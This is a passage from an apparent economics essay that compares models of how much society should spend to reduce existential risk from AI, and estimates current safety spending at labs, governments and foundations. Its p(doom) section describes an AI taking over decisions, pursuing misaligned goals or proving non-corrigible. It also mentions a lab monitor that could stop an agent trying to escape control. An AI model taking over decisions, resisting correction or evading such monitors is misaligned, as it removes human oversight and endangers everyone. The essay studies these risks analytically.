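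|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The rounder figures mentioned earlier come from Jones's (2025) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They differ most from the working paper's figures at θ = 2, where the acceptable risk in the slides is 2% or less.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

The figures drop sharply after the first row because a θ above 1 puts a ceiling on the value of a year of life (economists call this bounded utility). On a scale where a year at today's US living standard counts as 6, the ceiling is 7 with θ = 2 and 6.5 with θ = 3.

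With θ = 2, even infinite wealth can make a year of life at most one sixth better. If a year at today's living standard is worth 6, a year with infinite wealth is worth at most 7. People who would otherwise stay at today's living standard forever would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) existential risk, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also bring them closer to the ceiling. In Jones's calculation, it delivers half of the possible gain, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year approaches the ceiling quickly, so it is worth nearly as much as a singularity.

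If θ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility. Any risk of extinction short of certainty is then worth taking to reach infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing.

The ceiling doesn't apply to the value of longer lives. Jones's planner discounts the future by 2% a year, of which one percentage point reflects people's chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the same stream of yearly wellbeing worth a third more. A 75% chance of something worth a third more is as good as what people have now, so they would accept up to a 25% risk for the medical gains alone. This part of the calculation doesn't involve θ, so the acceptable risk remains above 25% even at θ = 3. But the assumed medical gain is enormous, since life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 200.

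Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the acceptable risk for a singularity at θ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all future generations would also live longer.

How much AI risk people will accept also depends on how much they consume now. With θ = 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, compared with six years for the average person. The poorer person would want to run an AI with a 2% yearly existential risk, but the average person would refuse. Jones draws the same contrast between poor and rich countries in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from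 SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. He adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

Jones's simpler model assumes that growth stops when people switch the AI off. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, allows 2% growth without AI, which makes it less attractive to risk using AI. The optimal period of use falls from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. Houlden also models a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause lowers welfare because it delays the benefits of growth. It raises welfare, by up to 3.3%, if θ is low and either people discount the future very little or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%.

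### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats extinction as something that happens at once or not at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose latest version dates from April 2026, Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business also allow for a catastrophe that comes decades later. They divide the future into a chain of four uncertain steps:

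- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans.
- p2 is the probability that such an AI takes over the important decisions.
- p3 is the probability that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing, in which case everyone dies immediately.
- p4 is the probability that an AI with good goals is not "corrigible", meaning that it cannot correct those goals when circumstances change or it learns something new. Everyone then dies later.

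The total probability of doom is

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every step has a probability of one half, the probability of immediate doom is 12.5% and that of delayed doom is 6.25%, or about 19% in total. Growiec and Prettner assign illustrative values to well-known people's views, but stress that they chose these values themselves.

An AI could take over without being hostile to people. It might pursue a goal that has nothing to do with them and use up the energy they need. Or it might pursue a version of human consumption that omits something vital, such as fresh water, or includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Delayed doom could come from side effects that build up as the economy grows, or from an AI that stops working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

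In this model, faster growth requires a dangerous AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back a fully automated economy. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it could grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically risen by 20 to 30% a year. The authors call the case in which everything goes well "cornucopia".

They measure welfare by adding up utility over all future time, with a discount rate ρ:

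W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt, where u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption measured in multiples of a subsistence level, so utility is zero when C is 1. Welfare without a takeover, W0, uses 1.75% growth. Welfare in the cornucopia, WA, uses the faster rate. If extinction comes after T years, the sum stops there, which gives WB. A planner facing both kinds of doom compares W0 with

(1 − p3) × [p4 × WB + (1 − p4) × WA]

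If doom can only happen immediately, the largest tolerable p3 is 1 − W0/WA. The calculations use values of θ from 0.7 to 2, discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, and growth rates after a takeover from 5% to 40%. The preferred case uses θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

### How much risk their planner tolerates

At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction with θ = 1, 0.28% with θ = 1.5, and about 0.001% with θ = 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the figure for θ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but its table and later discussion support 0.28%.) With θ = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because welfare in the cornucopia is infinite.

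Even if the AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner with θ = 1 would still want it as long as people had at least 42 years first. The minimum rises to 196 years with θ = 1.5 and 379 years with θ = 2. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 carries only 0.28% of the total weight, so the 196-year minimum is the same tolerance as before, expressed in years.

Discounting also explains why the planner with θ = 1.5 worries less about an AI that goes wrong later. If the immediate risk is 0.003%, this planner would accept a 1.2% chance that the AI turns out not to be corrigible and kills everyone after fifty years. With θ = 2, the planner would refuse the AI at that immediate risk, however corrigible it was. Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that keeps rising with consumption and that nobody spends anything to reduce. In their preferred case, the planner never accepts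 this risk.

With θ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of about 5%, several thousand times the 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner's model. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value a year of life. Jones chooses the constant in his utility function to match the value of a statistical life (VSL), whereas Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, which then determines the value of life. Bounded utility cannot explain the gap, since both models have it when θ = 2.

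Their published tables are consistent with starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That number looks like typical yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. At that starting level, the value of a year of life depends heavily on θ. The table below shows this value and the tolerated risks, and the last column recalculates those risks with Jones's value of six.

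| θ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk, published | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

One year of life would be worth about $20 million with θ = 1.5 and more than $2 billion with θ = 2. Nobody who valued their life that highly would drive to work or take a dangerous job for an extra $1,000 a year. If the subsistence level were $500 a year instead of $1, the tolerated risk would be 6.4% at θ = 1.5 and 0.6% at θ = 2. The paper's finding that people with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk therefore comes mostly from its choice of subsistence level. The result at θ = 1 is more credible because a year of life is then worth about $500,000, only twice Jones's figure.

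### Giving up consumption every year, forever

The paper's other question is how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk if nobody can stop AI from arriving. The planner compares two worlds with explosive growth: one where AI may kill everyone, and one where AI is perfectly safe but people give up a fixed fraction of their consumption every year, forever. The willingness to pay is the fraction that makes the two worlds equally good.

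The authors work this out only for θ = 1, where the formula is simple. Giving up a fraction w of consumption lowers utility by the same amount every year, however rich people are, so

w = 1 − e^(−ρ(WA − WR))

where WR is welfare in the risky world. (The printed formula has W0 in place of WA, but the published numbers come from WA.)

In the central case, an average future year in the cornucopia has a utility of about 20.8 after discounting. A 10% risk of immediate extinction lowers expected utility by a tenth of that, or 2.08. With logarithmic utility, people in a safe world would lose the same amount if their consumption fell to about an eighth of what it would otherwise be. The results for this and the other risks, at a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, are as follows.

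| Risk that the payment removes | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then 1% chance of extinction after 50 years | 25% |

For the last row, the paper states that the planner would pay at least 10% under all its assumptions about growth and discounting. The figures in its table range from 12%, for a 5% discount rate and 5% growth, to 98%, for a very patient planner and 40% growth.

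These 1% probabilities apply only after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner connect them with the view of Yann LeCun, one of the experts least worried about AI, and conclude that even he should favour large payments. But in their illustration of his view, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over, so the probability of doom is about 0.01% rather than 2%. Multiplying the loss of welfare by the chance of a takeover reduces the payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%. It would be lower still if the takeover were decades away.

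The paper presents θ = 1 as the cautious choice and leaves out higher values because the planner would then either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything to make it safe. With θ = 2, the same formulas imply giving up 99.98% of consumption to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction. A person who now consumes $47,000 a year would drop to about $9 and wait 28 years for explosive growth to restore their original consumption. This is another consequence of setting subsistence at a dollar a year, and a good reason not to treat the 25% as a lower bound.

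### From willingness to pay to a budget

The 25% and Jones's published optimal share of 15.8% measure different things, although both are yearly percentages and both involve a risk of about 1%. The 25% is what people would pay every year, forever, for complete safety, and it would protect a future of explosive growth rather than life as it is now.

The table starts from Growiec and Prettner's published case and removes these differences by changing one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes. All rows use θ = 1 and a 3% discount rate.

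| Change | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| Published case | 25% |
| Remove the delayed risk, leaving a 1% chance of immediate extinction | 19% |
| Consumption grows by 1.75% a year, not 30% | 11% |
| A year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, as in Jones's 2025 paper | 5% |
| People pay for ten years, not forever | 18% |
| The catastrophe would come after ten years, not at once | 14% |

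The prospect of explosive growth nearly doubles the payment, because extinction would destroy a much richer future. The effect is larger with a higher θ. If a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption and θ is 2, people would give up 9% of their consumption forever to remove a 1% risk when growth is slow, and 43% when growth is 30% a year. The payment rises in this case because people who have become thousands of times richer would hardly notice it, even though growth doesn't make the future much more valuable.

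Paying forever makes the yearly share look smaller. At a 3% discount rate, ten years of payments carry about a quarter of the weight of permanent payments, so the yearly share over ten years must be more than three times as high to represent the same sacrifice. A permanent payment also falls mostly on people in the future, who would be richer. After ten years of 30% growth, consumption would be twenty times today's level, and someone who gave up a quarter of it would still have fifteen times as much as now.

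After all the changes, the willingness to pay is 14% a year for ten years, close to the 11% that Jones's assumptions gave earlier for the same risk. The two models agree fairly well when applied to the same purchase, and most of their apparent disagreement comes from their assumptions about growth and the value of life.

The 14% is still only the most people would pay to remove the risk, and how much they should spend depends on what safety costs. In the corrected model, people facing a 1% risk should spend nothing on safety if it is as expensive as in Jones's baseline. But if complete safety cost 1% of GDP a year for ten years, they should buy it at once and would be far better off.

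Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their figures support this only if the extra money could fund effective safety work, and they do not model whether it could. A high willingness to pay does show that cost alone is a poor objection to a programme that would work.

### When there are several catastrophes to prevent

People who would give up a quarter of their consumption to be safe from AI might also give up a quarter to be safe from engineered pandemics, and another quarter to avoid nuclear war. But they could not sensibly pay as much to remove each threat as they would if it were the only one. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society shouldn't always prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one, considered alone, would be worth more than it costs.

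Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would leave a quarter of it. The example assumes no discounting and sets θ to 2. Preventing a catastrophe requires giving up a fraction of consumption both today and at the later date.

People would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one they faced. If they faced two, they would give up 40% to prevent either one alone, because they would expect the other to make them poorer and would therefore place a higher value on the consumption they saved. To prevent both, they would give up 60%, less than the 80% sum of the separate amounts, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

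Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35%. Preventing either one alone passes a cost-benefit test, since people would give up 40% to do it. But someone who has already given up 40% to prevent one would give up only a third of what is left to prevent the other, less than the 35% it costs. The best policy is therefore to prevent only one.

Dealing with the worst threat first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing one of them has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. Society should prevent that one if it can afford only one project, but it does best by preventing the other two instead. A government that decided AI safety was worth the price before it considered pandemics could therefore choose the wrong set of projects.

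The catastrophes in their model reduce consumption rather than kill people. If θ is above 1, a threat of future poverty makes it more valuable to prevent other losses. A threat of extinction from another source, such as a pandemic, makes it less valuable to prevent extinction from AI, because everyone may die anyway. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The effect is small at plausible levels of risk. People would pay 18.7% of consumption to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction, or 18.2% if they also faced a background risk of 0.2% a year.

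People can't give up more than all of their consumption, so the amounts they would pay to remove two separate risks can't simply be added. Under Growiec and Prettner's formula, people would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction from AI, and the same to remove an equal and independent chance from a pandemic, but 98% to remove both. This interaction matters little for spending on the scale of Jones's 1% of GDP. With θ = 2, a society that already spends 1% of its income on preventing pandemics values its next dollar of consumption only about 2% more than it would without that spending, so it can judge an AI programme of the same size almost independently.

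## How the right share changes as the economy grows

Jones's 2025 model assumes that there is one risk, that it ends on a single date, and that people spend a constant share of income on reducing it until then. In other growth models, risk can rise and fall over centuries, and the share of income that people should spend on safety changes as they get richer.

### Why richer people buy more safety

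*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) models research as a game of Russian roulette. Each round usually produces an idea that raises consumption, but occasionally causes a disaster that kills the people who took the risk. As in Jones's 2024 model of AI, people with a θ of 1 or more accept less risk as they get richer, and eventually stop doing research. If θ is below 1, the value of life never grows faster than consumption, so research can continue forever.

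The main model adds research that saves lives. Jones (2013), in an earlier version of *Life and Growth*, divides scientists between ideas for consumption goods and ideas for life-saving goods, and divides workers between making the two. A person's yearly risk of death is

δ = h^(−b)

where h is the amount of life-saving goods per person and b is the percentage by which mortality falls when h rises by 1%. The best division of workers satisfies

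safety workers / consumption workers = b × δ × value of a life in years of consumption

This has the same form as the equation for s/(1 − s) in Jones's 2025 model. As the economy grows, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life is worth more relative to consumption. Mortality falls at b times the growth rate of life-saving goods, and the relative value of life rises at about θ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption. The safety share therefore climbs towards 100% if

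θ > 1 + b

If b is 0.3, doubling life-saving goods cuts mortality by 19%. If θ is 2, doubling consumption roughly doubles the relative value of life, so the ratio of safety workers to consumption workers should rise by about 60%. If θ is only 1.2, the value of life rises by 15%, which is too little to offset the fall in deaths, so the safety share shrinks.

Total output still grows as the safety share rises, but more and more of the growth goes to safety. With θ = 2, b = 0.3 and typical returns to research, consumption would grow about half as fast as it could.

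Jones estimates from trends in mortality and health spending that b is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the condition holds if θ is above about 1.3. He also finds that health research's share of all US research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to 25% in 2007. That fits the theory, though health spending could have risen for other reasons. People also buy health care largely for themselves, which they can't do with protection from extinction.

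The evidence on θ is mixed. Two studies that Jones cites followed the value of life over time and found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which implies a θ of around 2. A review comparing many separate studies found that the value of life rose more slowly than income. If the review is right, or if θ is between 0.3 and 0.8 as Lashkari's evidence suggests, richer societies should spend a smaller share on safety.

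### Danger that rises with technology

In Jones's main model, progress in consumption goods never makes anyone less safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, changed this in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner (2019) makes the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depend on the size of the whole economy:

δ = k × C^a / H^b

C is total consumption, H is the total amount of safety goods, and k sets the overall level of danger. If a is smaller than b, an economy that devotes a constant share to safety gets safer as it grows. If a is larger than b, the same economy gets more dangerous as it grows, and people must keep moving workers and scientists into safety to survive. If a is much larger than b, safety research can't keep up, and catastrophe is certain in the long run no matter what anyone does.

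Aschenbrenner thinks a is probably larger than b, because technological danger has grown over the past century even though safety efforts rose from almost nothing. He calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". If returns to research are at the low end of the usual estimates, an a of 0.5 and a b below one third would be enough to produce it. These are guesses, since nobody has good data on the risk or on past safety spending.

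He later developed the theory with the economist Philip Trammell. The full model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, is simpler. Technology A sets the most that people could consume. They withhold a share s for safety and consume the rest:

C = A(1 − s)

δ = k × A^a × (1 − s)^b

The share s includes both safety spending and the consumption people lose when a government bans a dangerous product or production method. The authors assume that b is larger than a, so a society that held its consumption constant and put all further growth into safety would become safer. Without this assumption, only a collapse in consumption could prevent a catastrophe.

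A planner deciding whether to let people consume 1% more compares two effects. The extra consumption adds utility in proportion to C^(1−θ). It also raises the yearly risk by b%, which puts the whole value of the future, V, in more danger. At the optimum the two are equal:

C^(1−θ) = b × δ × V

While people are poor, the left-hand side is larger even if they withhold nothing, so the planner adopts every new technology as it arrives and the risk grows with A. As people get richer, the gain from consuming more shrinks and V rises, until withholding something becomes worthwhile. From then on, the risk must equal C^(1−θ)/(bV). If θ is above 1, utility and therefore V have upper limits, and the risk falls as consumption grows. If θ is 1.5, quadrupling consumption at least halves the risk.

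Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists have proposed for pollution. Their curve gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils, when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay much for safety. The philosopher David Thorstad had complained that writers on existential risk mostly asserted that such a period exists without defending the claim.

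The share withheld, s, has to approach 100% because growth in technology, A, keeps adding risk. If s stopped at 90%, A would keep growing and the risk would start to rise again. People still get richer because A grows faster than the remaining share, 1 − s, shrinks.

If θ is 1 or below, the planner also withholds more and more, but the risk falls too slowly. The sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The hopeful result therefore depends on the same disputed parameter as Jones's result.

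### A numerical path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with θ = 1.5, a 2% discount rate, 2% growth in technology, a = 1 and b = 2. They set today's risk at about 0.1% a year. Solving their equations for several dates gives the following path.

| Years from now | Possible consumption (today = 1) | Share withheld for safety | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
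| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 27% | 2.0 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 61% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 89% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 403 | 97% | 14 | 0.05% |

The risk peaks in about 25 years, when the planner first withholds anything. Less than a tenth of the total risk comes before the peak, because the risk then takes centuries to decline. The chance of surviving all future dangers is about 65%.

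Today's risk of 0.11% a year is slightly more than 1% over a decade, about the same as in Jones's baseline. The first dollar withheld today would buy about 45 cents' worth of safety, close to the 42 cents in the corrected version of Jones's model. Both models recommend spending nothing for now, but in this model the danger and the value of life keep rising until spending on safety becomes worthwhile.

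Zero safety spending is optimal at first partly because of the shape of the risk function, as the authors acknowledge. If the first safety measures were extremely effective, the planner would buy some of them immediately, even while the risk was still rising. In Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation, about 5% of workers are already in the safety sector today.

### When faster growth makes people safer

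Total risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the time people spend at that level. If yearly risk depends only on the level, moving through the dangerous levels twice as fast halves the exposure. In the example above, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A lasting acceleration also helps because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now.

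Aschenbrenner's draft gives a similar result. Thirty years of faster population growth, which speeds up research in his model, raise the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. But a temporary boom that leaves the economy no larger in the end lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, since people bear the extra danger without becoming permanently richer.

Stopping growth eventually leads to existential catastrophe in these models, but slowly. If technology stayed at today's level in the numerical example, with no spending on safety, the risk would remain at 0.11% a year and add up to 66% over a thousand years, compared with 35% over all time if growth continued. But stopping growth would be safer for roughly the first 270 years. Over the next century, the risk would be 10% without growth and 14% with it. The safety argument for growth therefore depends on caring about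 the distant future, and doesn't apply to someone who cares only about people alive today.

It also matters whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Suppose each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, as in Jones's Russian roulette. Doubling the speed of research then doubles the yearly risk but halves the time needed to make the same inventions, so total risk stays the same. If faster research is also more careless, so that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, total risk doubles. A planner can offset this by spending more on safety, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model often more than offsets it. They warn that the model exaggerates this effect because, in it, the same safety spending covers any number of simultaneous experiments. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment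 that every laboratory needs.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

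None of this shows that faster AI development is safer, because the result concerns an acceleration of all technology together. The 2024 version notes that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace. Similarly, a government could slow the most dangerous AI research while letting the rest of the economy grow. The authors also say they are not arguing against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

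### Spending now or later

In Jones's 2025 model, the danger ends after T years whether or not people spend anything to reduce it, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it fades only because people keep spending more to contain it.

Income growth would change the optimal share in Jones's model too. Suppose his ten-year, 1% risk arrived when people were richer, and a given share of GDP still removed the same fraction of it. With θ = 2 and the cost counted every year, spending would become worthwhile once people were 2.1 times as rich as today. The optimal share would be about 4% of GDP at three times today's income and 7.5% at four times. Reaching the break-even income would take 38 years at 2% growth, but less than three at the 30% growth that some economists expect from advanced AI.

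Later generations could afford protection more easily, but that is a reason to delay spending only when the danger is also far off. It doesn't justify putting off protection against a catastrophe that may come in five years.

Spending early on safety research also has the advantage that the knowledge it produces lasts. The simplest growth model leaves this out. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, consuming less lowers the risk only in the year when people do it. Jones's 2016 model and Aschenbrenner's draft include lasting safety ideas, but over centuries rising incomes have a larger effect and spending still shifts towards the future. In Gan's 18-month model, by contrast, the best plan puts most of the extra safety research at the start.

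### Adopting a technology while learning about it

The planners in these growth models know how dangerous each technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, drop that assumption. In their model, a new technology such as generative AI makes many industries more productive, but people could misuse it and cause a disaster. Society doesn't know in advance whether that will happen, but each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safer than people feared.

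Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have about a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower the chance that it is dangerous to 27%, and after twenty to 12%. It makes sense to use the technology first where a disaster would do little damage and to extend it to riskier industries as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) expresses this as a damage threshold, which depends on how likely people think a disaster is and how much more productive the new technology is than the old one. It is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later.

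Waiting is valuable because some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology after a disaster. This also explains the paper's odd result that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Faster improvement would soon make a disaster much worse. Private firms adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage.

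When people can learn, they give up the most consumption for safety at the start, when they know least, and relax the restrictions if experience is good. This reverses the timing in the growth models. But if people learn by using the technology, as in a 2025 model by Joshua Gans that Gan describes, learning generally favours faster adoption.

Learning from disasters works poorly for extinction, because nobody would survive to apply what was learned. A long period without disasters is also weak evidence of safety if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that if AI is going to take over important decisions, people have to give it the right goals beforehand, with no room for trial and error. Gradual adoption would then help only if the failures of weaker systems showed how stronger ones will behave.

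### If AI advances within a few years

The growth models describe slow change. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader asked why its graphs cover hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over about 20 to 100. The wealth effect is very small over short periods. Five years of 2% growth make people 10% richer and, with θ = 2, raise the relative value of life by only about 13%. If AI becomes dangerous within five years, the right budget depends on the danger and on what safety work can achieve, and very little on income growth.

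The models also tie danger to output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same variable, A, for how much people could consume and how much harm they could do, so nobody becomes able to destroy the world without also becoming richer. AI could easily increase the capacity for harm without a matching increase in wealth, as Jones's argument about weak links implies.

Suppose the risk in the numerical example rose tenfold, to about 1.1% a year, while incomes and technology stayed the same. The planner who would have waited 25 years should then give up about 36% of consumption immediately. A smooth curve fitted to past growth would not predict this change.

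Another assumption is that people can buy safety whenever they want it. Some measures do work quickly, such as a ban on a particular use of AI. Others need trained staff or years of research, and a government that waits until the danger is obvious may find nothing useful to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In their example, humanity has a chance of surviving if dangerous technology grows slowly enough, but speeding it up makes catastrophe certain. Rapid AI progress could create the same problem if safety research depends on slow experiments or on negotiations between governments. The problem would be less serious if AI also accelerated the safety work.

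The planner is the least realistic part of the model. Countries built nuclear weapons because they feared one another, not because they were too poor to care about safety, and becoming richer doesn't remove that fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a similar pressure on companies, which may hand decisions to AI to avoid being overtaken by competitors that do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. That condition is hard to meet over several centuries, because governments have time to correct mistakes. But if the dangerous period lasts only a few years, an ordinary delay in passing a law or agreeing a treaty could last the whole period.

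## What is actually spent, and why it is so much less

Jones guessed in 2025 that the world was spending about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk from AI. One percent of US GDP is $310 billion, more than 300 times as much. One large AI company has since published enough about itself for a rough check, and the guess now looks low. But any total depends heavily on what counts as mitigation.

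### What to count

The narrowest count includes research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, the government institutes that run such tests, and protection of AI models against theft. Even this count is hard to make, because safety work overlaps with commercial work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limits on AI development. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety. An estimate of safety spending based on their definition would therefore be somewhat low.

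A broader count of spending would include the cost of monitoring AI systems as they work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that one automated monitor at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. Most of what it catches is presumably ordinary error, but it might also stop a system trying to escape control. Nobody has a good way to estimate what fraction of its cost belongs in Jones's budget.

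The broadest measure of spending also includes the output lost when AI arrives later. Jones's figure of 4% of GDP for Covid-19 was entirely lost output, so a fair comparison should include it here too. Anthropic has told investors that it sometimes delays or restricts new models so that safety measures can keep up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. Delaying a model that would raise revenue by a fifth would cost the company about $1.1 billion a month. Society would lose less than that if customers bought from a rival in the meantime. The cost of delay could still easily exceed what Anthropic spends on safety research, but no public accounts show how long the delays were or what they cost.

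### Spending inside AI companies

The largest unknown is how much companies spend on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and gives a snapshot of the company's own work. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

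Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares allows a rough estimate of safety spending in dollars. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.56 billion of that, or $22 billion at a yearly rate. Gan infers from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of compute spending. The rest covers research and some internal use. If research took between half and three quarters of the total, safety's 6% share of research compute cost between $670 million and $1 billion a year at the second-quarter rate.

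This figure is rough because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter's spending, and that share depends on labels that Anthropic calls best-effort. It also leaves out salaries, and a hundred safety researchers paid $1 million each would add $100 million. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% probably understates safety's share of the company's total effort. But some of the 6% may be work that the company would have done anyway to sell a reliable product.

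Even so, a single company may now spend roughly as much on safety as Jones guessed for the whole world a year earlier. Most of the growth comes from spending on compute, which quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If safety's share was the same in 2025, the equivalent figure that year was only about $170 million to $250 million.

Companies have sometimes promised more. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as a company's total grows. If the total doubles every six months, a fifth of today's stock is about 0.3% of the stock three years later. In 2024, a group of prominent AI scientists asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of research compute would cost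 $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to monitor their models but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### Governments and foundations

Public and charitable budgets are easier to see, though the clearest figures are old. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American counterpart in the 2024 budget. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), long the field's largest donor, invited applications in early 2025 for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research.

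Together these come to a little under $200 million. The sum is only a rough indication of scale, because the three amounts cover different periods and leave out other countries, smaller donors and more recent spending. But Anthropic's safety compute alone costs several times as much as these public and charitable budgets combined. In September 2025, Chevalier noted that the US president and Congress were cutting spending on AI risk in the 2026 budget.

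### How large is the gap?

The table compares four possible totals with Jones's two benchmarks, using a US GDP of $31 trillion and a world GDP of about $120 trillion. The $3 billion row assumes that Anthropic spends $1 billion and that four rivals each have as much research compute as Anthropic but devote half as large a share of it to safety. The $10 billion row assumes that ten companies each spend as much as Anthropic, which is probably an overestimate.

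| Yearly spending | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | $100 billion is larger by a factor of | 1% of US GDP is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion (the public and charitable sums above) | 0.0006% | 0.0002% | 500 | 1,550 |
| $1 billion (Jones's guess) | 0.003% | 0.0008% | 100 | 310 |
| $3 billion | 0.01% | 0.003% | 33 | 103 |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.008% | 10 | 31 |

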